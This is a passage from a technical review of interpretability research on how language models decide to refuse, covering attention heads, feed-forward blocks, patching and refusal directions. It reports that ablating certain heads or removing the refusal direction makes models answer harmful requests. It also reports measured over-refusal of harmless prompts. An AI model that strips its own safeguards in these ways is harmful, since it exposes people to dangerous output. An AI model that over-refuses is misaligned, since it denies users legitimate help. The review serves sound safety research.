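where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is whatever shift makes the masks add up to $k$. A larger budget raises every mask, so the parts in a small set also belong to every larger one, like the nested dolls that give the method its name. One training run then yields an ordering that researchers can cut at any size. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind tasks such as arithmetic, the method scored 5.6 on average, and the runner-up 1.95.

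Arora and colleagues studied refusal by comparing two Llama models with their base versions, which had only been pre-trained. They ranked groups of weights by how much refusals depended on the changes post-training had made to them. To test whether these changes caused refusals, they reset the top 2% of weights in the 1-billion-parameter model, and the top 1% in the 8-billion-parameter model, to their pre-trained values. Most refusals disappeared, while scores for mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original. Resetting the same number of weights chosen by an older gradient-based method harmed instruction following much more. The choice of weights therefore mattered, and at least some of the changes that produce refusals can be separated from the other effects of post-training.

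A small set of weights can still be scattered across the whole network. Arora and colleagues found little localisation in the 1-billion-parameter model, though the selected weights were slightly underrepresented in the early layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the second quarter of the layers contained far more than its share of the selected weights. Value weights, which determine what information an attention head passes on, were also heavily overrepresented. Almost none of the selected weights were in the vectors that represent input tokens.

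In a 32-layer model, the second quarter is layers 8 to 15, which include the block that Zong and colleagues' searches picked first. One of their pairs was also built on Llama-3.1-8B. Two quite different interventions therefore point to roughly the same depth in the same model family, which is probably the strongest reason to suspect that refusal depends on the middle layers.

The two studies appear to disagree about attention, perhaps partly because the researchers counted different things. Zong and colleagues counted the refusals restored by all the weights of one kind, while Arora and colleagues asked which kinds of weights were over-represented relative to their number. Feed-forward weights could have a larger total effect even if a typical value weight matters more. Tests of faithfulness could show whether this explains the whole disagreement.

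### How the training method moves refusal

The components that refusal depends on may differ between versions of the same model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse using three methods. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe before the answer, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find which components raised or lowered the tendency to refuse.

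In Llama, the largest effects shifted from attention to feed-forward blocks. After ordinary fine-tuning, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal (−0.33 on a normalised scale). After training with reasoning, the feed-forward block in layer 31 dominated and promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. Qwen relied mostly on feed-forward blocks whatever the training method. In Gemma, many components had similar effects after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO. After training with reasoning, the effects were uneven, and feed-forward blocks again had the largest ones.

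When Nguyen and colleagues patched the residual stream, the strongest effects were in late layers in all three models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the work pointing to layers 8 to 11. By the last layers, the residual stream contains everything the earlier layers contributed, so replacing it there carries over a decision that may have formed much earlier. The middle layers may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and later layers may turn that distinction into the word "Sorry".

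Two weaknesses limit the comparison. Because ORPO needs pairs of responses, Nguyen and colleagues used a different training set for it than for the other two methods, and some of its effects may come from the data. Some of the rankings were also unstable. When they resampled the prompts, the new ranking of Gemma's components correlated with the original at 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning. The reliability of a list of Gemma's "top refusal components" therefore depends on which of these models it describes.

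The training method also changed how often the models refused harmless requests. On XSTest, the benchmark with prompts like the Python one, Gemma refused 36.0% of these requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.6% after ORPO and 0.8% after training with reasoning. Llama refused 59.6%, 34.4% and 42.8%, respectively. Training with reasoning nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma, but over-refusal remained common in Llama.

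In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found similar variety when they applied six preference-training methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used probes to measure how clearly each layer distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones. Two methods made the distinction clearer, two left it about the same, and two, including ORPO, blurred it in the Llama and Qwen models. The probes measured preference in general, so the results provide little direct evidence about refusal. ORPO also badly damaged the Llama model, cutting its average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the internal changes in that model may partly reflect the damage.

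A developer who retrains a model to reduce over-refusal should therefore map its refusals again. The maps from Zong, Yu, Arora, Nguyen and their colleagues also may not hold for models of other sizes. They all come from models with between one and nine billion parameters, and Arora and colleagues found different patterns in their two models, which suggests that the pattern can change even within that range.

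### Applying a map to one refusal

A developer studying the Python request in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could use these maps to choose which layers and heads to examine first. They could reasonably check the middle layers before the first few, and start with SafeSeek's 31 heads instead of all 1,024. But each of these results is an average or a count over a set of prompts. Arora and colleagues note that their method learns one set of scores for a whole dataset, and they leave scores for individual examples to future work.

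A map also depends on the prompts used to make it, and researchers usually use harmful ones. In Zong and colleagues' larger test, layers 8 to 11 alone restored 13 of 100 refusals of harmful requests but only 1 of 100 refusals of harmless ones. So the block that restored the most justified refusals would, on its own, be a poor explanation of why a model refused a harmless question. All the feed-forward weights together restored 33 of the mistaken refusals, so most of those 33 seem to depend on other blocks or on several blocks at once.

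A component's rank on the map also doesn't show whether it pushes the model towards refusing or answering. In Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, the head with the largest effect was in layer 30, and on average it pushed the model towards answering. A developer who saw only its rank might blame it for the Python refusal.

Before explaining a single refusal, the developer should also check that it happens reliably. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice on 256 harmless prompts, using the same hardware and software and always choosing the most probable token. The model refused 18 prompts in the first run that it answered in the second. If the Python request is one of these borderline cases, a tiny numerical difference may be enough to change the outcome, and no component on the map will account for it. If the refusal recurs, the developer can patch the candidate heads and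 feed-forward blocks on that prompt and measure what each one contributed.

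## Tracing one refusal to attention heads and feed-forward blocks

To measure what each head and feed-forward block contributed to the Python refusal, the developer needs the prompt that the model refuses and a nearly identical one that it answers. Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component added to the score for refusing. Activation interchange swaps one component's activation between the two runs to test whether that component affects the outcome. Knockout removes an early component to test whether later ones then contribute less.

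The two prompts should differ only in whatever caused the refusal, which is hard to arrange. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made minimal edits that removed the reason for refusing but kept the topic, key terms and structure. They built 269 sets of matched prompts and kept the 213 on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, so about one set in five failed on at least one model. Before using "How do I stop a Python process?" as the partner prompt, the developer should check that the model answers it.

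### Direct logit attribution

A model calculates a token's logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. Subtracting the unembedding vector for "To" from the one for "Sorry" gives a direction $d$. The larger the stream's dot product with $d$, the more probable "Sorry" is relative to "To".

Because the stream is a sum of what the components added, its dot product with $d$ is also a sum, with one term for each component. That term is the component's direct logit attribution:

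$$A_c = \Lambda(x_c)\cdot d, \qquad d = u_{\text{Sorry}} - u_{\text{To}}$$

Here $x_c$ is what component $c$ added at the last token of the prompt, $u$ is an unembedding vector, and $\Lambda$ is the rescaling that the model applies just before it computes logits. The rescaling depends on the whole stream, so it can't be divided exactly among the components. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, therefore calculates the scale once from the full stream and applies it to every component. Frank also averages over several tokens that can begin a refusal. To find what changed between two prompts, the developer subtracts each component's attribution in the answered run from its attribution in the refused run.

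Suppose, for example, that the network had only four components, the stream had only two numbers, and $d$ was (2, −1). If the head in layer 22 adds (0.9, −0.2) during the "kill" run, its attribution is 2 × 0.9 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 2.0. The other invented values work the same way:

| Component | Added in "kill" run | Attribution | Added in "stop" run | Attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
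| Head in layer 10 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Head in layer 22 | (0.9, −0.2) | 2.0 | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 25 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Head in layer 30 | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.7 | (0.0, 0.3) | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 2.9 | | −1.1 | 4.0 |

"Sorry" scores 2.9 higher than "To" in the first run and 1.1 lower in the second. The head in layer 22 accounts for 2.6 of the 4.0 difference, and the head in layer 30 works against refusing. The head in layer 10 adds almost nothing directly, but it may still matter, because the method counts only direct contributions. If the layer-10 head detected the word "kill" and passed that information to the layer-22 head, the method would attribute nearly all of the effect to the layer-22 head.

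A developer can catch some mistakes by checking that the separate contributions add up to the real total. OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that ignoring this step made the reconstructed total 3.05 times the real one, while including it brought the ratio to 0.9999.

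Frank applied direct logit attribution to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 1,152 attention heads. The prompts were about Chinese politics and came in pairs. For example, one prompt asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its partner asks what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. The heads with the largest attributions were in the last layers. Head 17 of layer 17 (L17.H17) ranked only 292nd over 120 pairs and contributed less than 1% of the total. The feed-forward blocks together contributed about 23% on these varied prompts and about 61% on prompts concentrated on one topic.

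### Activation interchange

Activation interchange is activation patching in both directions. Putting one head's "stop" activation into the "kill" run tests whether its "kill" activation is necessary for the refusal, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient.

Frank measures the effect using the model's own answer to the harmless prompt. The model first writes a short answer to "How do I stop a Python process?" Frank's score, $\ell$, is the average negative log-probability of that answer's tokens, so it is higher when the answer is less likely. For a head $h$:

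$$N_h = \ell(\text{kill}) - \ell(\text{kill};\, h \leftarrow \text{stop})$$

$$S_h = \ell(\text{stop};\, h \leftarrow \text{kill}) - \ell(\text{stop})$$

$N_h$ measures necessity and $S_h$ measures sufficiency. Frank divides both by the original gap, $\ell(\text{kill}) - \ell(\text{stop})$, to turn them into percentages. If the answer scores 2.5 after "kill" and 0.5 after "stop", the gap is 2.0. A swap that lowers the first score to 2.4 gives a necessity of 5%, and a swap that raises the second score to 0.52 gives a sufficiency of 1%.

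Frank ran the interchange test on only ten of the 1,152 heads in Qwen. To choose them, Frank screened the heads with direct attribution, then weakened a direction associated with sensitive content in each candidate's output and kept the ten with the largest effects. L22.H7 ranked first, closing 8.8% of the gap, and L17.H17 ranked sixth with 1.8%. In the interchange test, L17.H17 had the strongest combined result, with an average necessity of 1.13% and sufficiency of 0.34%.

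To see whether chance could explain this, Frank ran 10,000 trials, randomly reversing the signs of the pairs' results in each. None produced a combined result as large as the original, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, since swapping the head closed about one ninetieth of the gap. One of the other 1,142 heads might have a stronger effect.

Frank calls L17.H17 a "gate" that triggers a response in later heads, and calls heads with some necessity but little sufficiency "amplifiers". Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft, and Gemma-2-2B, from Google, each had a candidate for the same role:

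| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen result is weaker evidence about refusal than it first appears, because most of the pairs don't include a refusal. They compare an ordinary answer with an evasive, slanted or even factual one. An automatic count found that the model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. Two people who read the replies counted 22 and 44 refusals.

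The scoring method also makes it hard to separate refusal from topic. An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square, whether or not the model would refuse. A head that only carried information about the topic could therefore appear both necessary and sufficient. L17.H17 might be such a head, since its attention concentrates on the politically sensitive word. This would be less of a problem for the Python prompts, because the same instructions answer both.

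### Knocking out an early head

Interchange can suggest that an early head matters, but not which later components depend on it. In a knockout test, the developer sets the early head's output to zero, reruns the refused prompt and repeats the direct logit attribution. If a later head's contribution falls, it depended, directly or indirectly, on the early head.

In the four-component example, suppose that removing the layer-10 head reduces the layer-22 head's contribution from 2.0 to 0.4 and the feed-forward block's from 1.5 to 0.6, with no change in layer 30. Removing the head would then reduce the lead of "Sorry" over "To" by 2.6 points, from 2.9 to 0.3, even though the head's direct contribution is only 0.1. The model would still refuse, so a head can have a large effect on the internal calculation without being necessary for the refusal.

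When Frank removed L17.H17 from Qwen, the average contributions of five of the six later heads tested fell. The largest fall was 0.028, for L22.H7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 0.037. The contribution of the sixth head, L22.H6, rose by 0.018. One later head also became stronger in each of the other two models. In Phi it was L16.H13, which Frank describes as the top amplifier. If the gate only switched on the amplifiers, removing it would not strengthen any of them. Some of the later heads may partly compensate for the missing one, or the gate may normally suppress them.

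Frank also checked whether removing any other head from the middle of Qwen would have the same effect. On 20 pairs, removing L17.H17 weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing ten random heads from similar depths, one at a time, weakened them by 3.9% on average and by 7.7% at most. L17.H17 has a larger effect than the random heads, but part of that effect would come from removing any head.

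Very small changes are also unreliable because they can appear in earlier layers, which removing a head can't affect. When Frank removed the gate in layer 13 of Gemma, the measured contribution of a head in layer 12 fell by 0.001. Frank attributes such changes to the final rescaling, which shifts whenever the rest of the stream does.

Feed-forward blocks had larger effects than the gate in Qwen. Using a different internal score, Frank found an average necessity of between 5.2 and 8.7 for the most important feed-forward blocks, and about 2 for L17.H17. A block is much larger than a head, so the two are not directly comparable. But feed-forward blocks also dominated in the versions of Qwen3-8B that Nguyen and colleagues trained. After preference training, for example, the strongest head had an effect of 0.19 on their scale and the strongest block 0.48. After training with written reasoning,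 though, the block in layer 31 worked strongly against refusal.

An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes*, on the International Conference on Machine Learning website, makes stronger claims than these results support. It calls the gate causally necessary and reports the same pattern in twelve models. In the revised version, Frank says the gate is not a self-contained refusal mechanism. In Phi, removing the gate alone barely changed how often people judged the replies to be refusals.

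In the revised version, Frank also limits the full analysis to three models. He ran only the screening and interchange tests on the other nine, where the selected heads had a necessity of 1.0% to 4.7%. There is no evidence that these heads have the same function as L17.H17. In Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to heads 51 layers apart.

### Ships and Sahara

Earlier researchers had looked for important heads by removing them one at a time. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, introduced the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, it is

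$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

where $p(q;\theta)$ is the full model's probability distribution for the next token and $p(q;\theta \setminus h)$ is the distribution with the head ablated. The score is zero if ablating the head changes nothing. In their main form of ablation, Zhou and colleagues left the head in place but made it attend equally to every position it could see, so that it could no longer pick out particular words.

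Ships is a single-decision attribution because it scores each head on one request. To test it, Zhou and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring head for each harmful request. In Llama-2-7b-chat, this turned most refusals into answers. Most other heads had very little effect when ablated.

The score has a weakness as a measure of refusal, because any change in the next-token probabilities raises it. Suppose a model begins its refusals with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "I" (as in "I can't") 40% of the time. If ablating a head changes these figures to 20% and 80%, the head scores 0.38, though the model refuses as often as before. If ablating a different head lowers the chance of a refusal from 95% to 60%, and refusing and answering each have one possible first token, that head scores only 0.33. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so alike that any departure from the usual wording suggests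 a move towards answering. That may hold for the models and requests they tested, but a developer should check it before relying on the score. When Yu and colleagues later reviewed Ships, they described it as the average fall in the probability of a refusal, which would be a better measure but differs from the original.

Zhou and colleagues also defined a version of Ships for a whole dataset $Q$:

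$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r} \cos^{-1}\big(\sigma_r(U_\theta, U_h)\big)$$

To calculate it, they collect the last layer's activations for all the harmful requests and apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table of numbers. This gives $U_\theta$ for the full model and $U_h$ for the model without the head. Each $\sigma_r$ measures how closely the two sets of patterns line up, and the formula adds the angles between them. The score is large if ablating the head substantially changes how the model represents harmful requests.

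Because heads may work together, Zhou and colleagues added a search procedure called Sahara. It starts with an empty group, tries each head in turn, and adds the one that, together with the heads already in the group, changes the representation most. It then repeats this, usually up to five times. The effect on refusals was typically greatest with about three heads. With larger groups, the models began to produce nonsense.

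In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced a safety-trained Llama-2's attention weights with those of its pre-trained version, and the model stayed almost as safe. Refusal can apparently depend on heads that safety training hardly changed, which may be one reason Zong and colleagues restored so few refusals by transplanting attention weights.

Later researchers built on the idea that a few heads matter most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats this concentration as a weakness and proposes switching heads off at random during training, so that the model learns to spread refusal over more of them. *ASGuard* (2025) reruns Sahara, which selected heads in both early and late layers. The paper concludes that Sahara is good at finding heads with a general role in safety, while circuits are better for diagnosing specific mechanisms. Sahara's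 list could therefore omit the head that explains the Python refusal.

Some heads make refusal less likely, like the one in layer 30 of Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applied a probe that predicts refusal to each head's output in reasoning models. A small fraction of heads pushed the prediction strongly towards answering, and the paper also tested these heads by ablating them. A search only for heads whose removal ends refusals would miss such heads.

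### How many heads it takes

Reblitz-Richardson found that the process was spread much more widely in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The analysis measures how much each head adds along the layer 16 refusal direction, read at the last position before the model's reply. The leading head, L16.H23, supplied 11.7% of the heads' total, after a correction intended to isolate the part specific to refusal. The top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%.

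Feed-forward blocks supplied 38% of everything added along the refusal direction at that point. That 38% can't be added to the 45%, which is a share of the heads' contributions only. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson again found many contributing heads, and feed-forward blocks supplied 30%.

These percentages, like direct logit attribution, show where the signal entered the stream, not what would happen without a particular head. L16.H23's large contribution could depend on an earlier head whose own contribution is tiny, as in the four-component example. The measurement also stops at layer 16, so it leaves out the late layers, where Frank found the largest direct contributions in Qwen.

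This explains much of the apparent conflict with the results from Ships. The most important head that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2 was very near the start of the network, so ablating it changed the input to almost every later component. A model can depend heavily on one early head while dozens of later heads and feed-forward blocks supply the signal for "Sorry".

The 67 heads are only around 7% of the roughly one thousand in OLMo-3-7B, not far from the 3% that SafeSeek selected in a Llama model, but either set is too large for a short explanation to a programmer. No head in OLMo-3's top ten simply copied information about harm, so a programmer told only the largest contributor would not know what set off the refusal.

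### From averages to one prompt

Most of these numbers describe a set of prompts:

| Result | What it describes | What a single-prompt version would require |
|---|---|---|
| L17.H17 ranks 292nd in Qwen by direct attribution | Average over 120 pairs | One run of each prompt, with a check that the contributions add up |
| Necessity of 1.13% and sufficiency of 0.34% | Average over 120 pairs | Swaps in both directions on one pair, with a large enough gap to divide by |
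| Five of six later heads weakened | Average change over 120 pairs | The refused prompt with and without the head, and with random heads removed |
| Top ten heads supply 45% in OLMo-3, and feed-forward blocks 38% | Totals for the model, not for a particular request | The same breakdown for one request |
| Ships, original version | One request | Nothing more, though the score doesn't show whether the change favours answering |

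Frank ranks heads by the size of their average attribution, so a head's opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out. If a head adds 2 points towards refusing on half the prompts and 2 points towards answering on the other half, its average is zero and it ranks last. It might still be the largest contributor on the Python request.

Working on one pair takes little compute. Frank estimates that interchange requires about four runs per head for each pair, so testing all of Qwen's heads would take about 4,600 runs on the two Python prompts and about 550,000 on 120 pairs. With only one pair, the developer could test every head, including those with weak results in direct attribution.

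Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without running it. Nguyen and colleagues used such an estimate to choose which heads to test with actual patches. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two of these methods on ordinary tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions. The two methods' component scores for the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36. If that also holds for refusals, the developer should use the estimates only to narrow down the candidate components, then confirm the result with actual patches.

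The developer can't tell from a single pair how much a result varies across prompts. They could make several versions of the pair, such as "How can I kill a running Python process?" and "How can I stop a running Python process?", and keep only components that matter in most of them. Swapping random heads from the same layers would show how large an effect to expect from any swap. If the gap between the two prompts is small, the percentages will be unstable, and the developer should report the raw changes instead.

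A component can also pass all these tests without being specific to refusal. Li and Subramani built circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks. The same components recurred across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. With one of the two methods, the difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The circuits for different tasks shared many feed-forward blocks. To guard against this, the developer could repeat the analysis on a pair that the model answers both times, such as "How do I start a Python process?" and "How do I pause a Python process?" A feed-forward block that also ranks highly there probably helps the model process verbs in general.

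Finally, the developer should check whether any swap changes the reply. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this on individual refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including over-refusals of tasks such as translating an alarming sentence. They swapped one head at a time between a refused and an answered prompt. The best heads flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals and none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. So probably no single head is enough to flip the Python refusal.

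The developer would then have to test groups of heads. Qwen has more than 660,000 possible pairs of heads, not counting feed-forward blocks, so testing them all is impractical. A greedy search like Sahara's could find a group that changes the reply, but it could easily miss a smaller group or a different one that works just as well.

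## Reading what the refusal decision responds to

A developer who found a group of heads and feed-forward blocks that flips the Python refusal still wouldn't know what those components respond to. It could be danger in the request, the word "kill", or a pattern with no obvious name. To find out, researchers usually look for directions with a meaning they can test in the residual stream, which all the components write to. The best known is the refusal direction, which Reblitz-Richardson used to measure the contributions of OLMo-3's heads.

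### Computing the direction and scoring a prompt

Researchers collect some requests that a model refuses and some that it answers. For each one, they save the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x)$$

Here $R$ is the set of refused requests, $A$ is the set of answered ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$. To score a new prompt, researchers divide $r$ by its length to get the unit vector $\hat{r}$, then take the dot product $h(x) \cdot \hat{r}$, which is the prompt's projection onto the refusal direction.

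Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the average was (4, 5) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). With invented activations for the two Python prompts, the scores are:

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Distance from the answered average to the refused one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refused request | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 100% |
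| "How do I kill a Python process?" | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 56% |
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 12% |
| Average answered request | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0% |

The "kill" prompt looks more like a typical refused request than the "stop" prompt does. But an activation of (7, 0) would also score 4.2, because the part of an activation at right angles to the direction doesn't affect the score. In a real model, where each activation has thousands of numbers, very different prompts can get the same score.

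*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports measured values for Llama-3.1-8B, using cosine similarity instead of the projection. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, and a reference set of harmful prompts scored about 0.34. Questions on hazardous subjects that the model refused more often than not scored only 0.11 to 0.12, much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful set. The same questions in a different format scored about a third as high. No fixed threshold therefore separates refusals from answers, and a developer should compare scores only between prompts of the same form, such as the two Python questions.

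### The evidence for a single direction

The method became standard for refusal after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied it to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each token that the chat format adds after the user's text, then chose the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else.

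When Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, so the direction was necessary for those refusals. When they added it instead, the models refused harmless requests, so it was also sufficient. In one example, a model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying the poses could strain the body, although the added direction had caused the refusal.

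Choosing a direction by its effects is a stricter standard than choosing one that only predicts refusals. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes an attempt to read refusal from a model's activations with a probe, but withdraws the attempt because the evidence for the probe was only correlational.

Arditi and colleagues' evidence does not establish what the direction represents. They averaged over harmful and harmless instructions, not over refused and answered ones. The two divisions were nearly the same for their prompts, because the models refused almost everything harmful and answered almost everything harmless. The Python request is harmless but refused, so the two divisions would group it differently. A high score for this request could mean that the model represents it as harmful, is about to refuse it, or both.

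### One direction or many

Averaging produces a single direction even if the model uses several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for other directions. They looked for ones that made refusal more likely when added and less likely when removed, while changing the model's other answers as little as possible.

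They found whole regions of such vectors, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with no negative weights. The cones they found in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had up to five dimensions, although more of the vectors in the larger cones had weak effects. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

The basis vectors of a cone are at right angles, but this doesn't make them separate mechanisms. Removing one vector leaves the score on the other unchanged at that point in the network. Later layers then compute their outputs from the altered stream, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that the second score changed there. They therefore use a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $a$ and $b$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$,

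$$\cos(h_\ell, a) = \cos(h_\ell^{-b}, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h_\ell, b) = \cos(h_\ell^{-a}, b)$$

where $h_\ell^{-b}$ is the activation in a run without direction $b$. They found several directions that approximately met this criterion and still affected refusal, with weaker effects for those found later in the search.

This is good evidence that one direction doesn't capture everything that can change a refusal. It is weaker evidence that models use all these directions on ordinary prompts, since an optimiser can find vectors that change refusals even if the model never produces them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing a prompt's text could change the activation along one of the new directions. They acknowledged that they trained every direction towards the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

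Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used separate averages to compute a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, of requests that treat the model as a person, of incomplete questions, and of harmless requests that look dangerous. In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for unclear or impossible requests.

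Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues used them for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes its reply. They steered the models on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. In Llama, the hate speech direction made the model refuse all 200. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 88% of the harmful prompts and 85% of the harmless ones. Neither direction made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

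Some of this similarity is expected. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one also moves the activation half as far along the other. Differences would also be hard to see because most of the steering was strong enough to make the models refuse nearly everything. At lower strengths, the directions for unclear or impossible requests took effect slightly more gradually, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together.

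The wording of the refusals varied with the direction used. Steering with the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the safety directions produced replies about harm or the law. When the main safety direction was removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as people. Each direction can therefore cause a refusal without being necessary for the other kinds. Joad and colleagues attribute the directions' shared effect to a common core of sparse features.

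### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

Different kinds of refusal usually involve different subjects and vocabulary, which could explain some of the distance between Joad and colleagues' directions. Son and colleagues built matched prompts that allow a fairer comparison. Each set contains a question the model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge, a similar question it refuses for safety, and an answerable version of each. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The person is fictional in the question the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and real in the one it refuses for safety, where privacy is at stake.

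Son and colleagues computed a direction for each kind by subtracting the activations for the answerable versions. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. These values are higher than Joad and colleagues' typical values, perhaps partly because the wording was matched, and partly because each is the highest value across the layers.

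Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow geometrically from the cosine similarity, so they aren't further evidence of a shared mechanism. Their probes are more informative. Those trained to recognise safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. Probes trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

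The two directions differed mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues converted them into scores for words to see what they represent there. The part they shared favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between them had "presently" at one end, and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

The order is less certain than this suggests, because the probes for the two kinds of refusal already behaved differently in early layers. Some information about the grounds for refusing is therefore present well before the final layers. The model may turn that information into wording in the late layers. Either way, the programmer couldn't learn from a score on the common part whether the model had treated the Python request as dangerous or as a question it couldn't answer.

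### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the ambiguity in Arditi and colleagues' prompts by studying harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. They compared the activations for these requests with the average activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, at two token positions.

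At the last token of the user's text, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and wrongly refused requests were closer to the harmless group. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's markers, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same requests were closer to the refused group. If the Python request follows this pattern, the model represents it as harmless at the question mark and refuses it a few tokens later.

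Zhang, Chen and colleagues found earlier that wrongly refused requests lie closer to malicious requests than ordinary harmless ones do. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding above, because a request can be closer to the malicious group than most harmless requests are and still be closest to the harmless group.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position by subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this and the refusal direction in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to tell the two apart. They described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction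 tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The test shows that the directions have different effects, but a "No" is poor evidence about the judgement, because the refusal direction could just favour negative words. Their own example with a harmful request is consistent with this, since adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". On the forum LessWrong, they accepted that the direction may work in a shallow way, by leading the model to produce refusal words.

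Reblitz-Richardson later ran a similar steering test. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. It initially reversed 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but this effect disappeared in a stricter version of the test that used random directions for comparison. The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction therefore varies between models.

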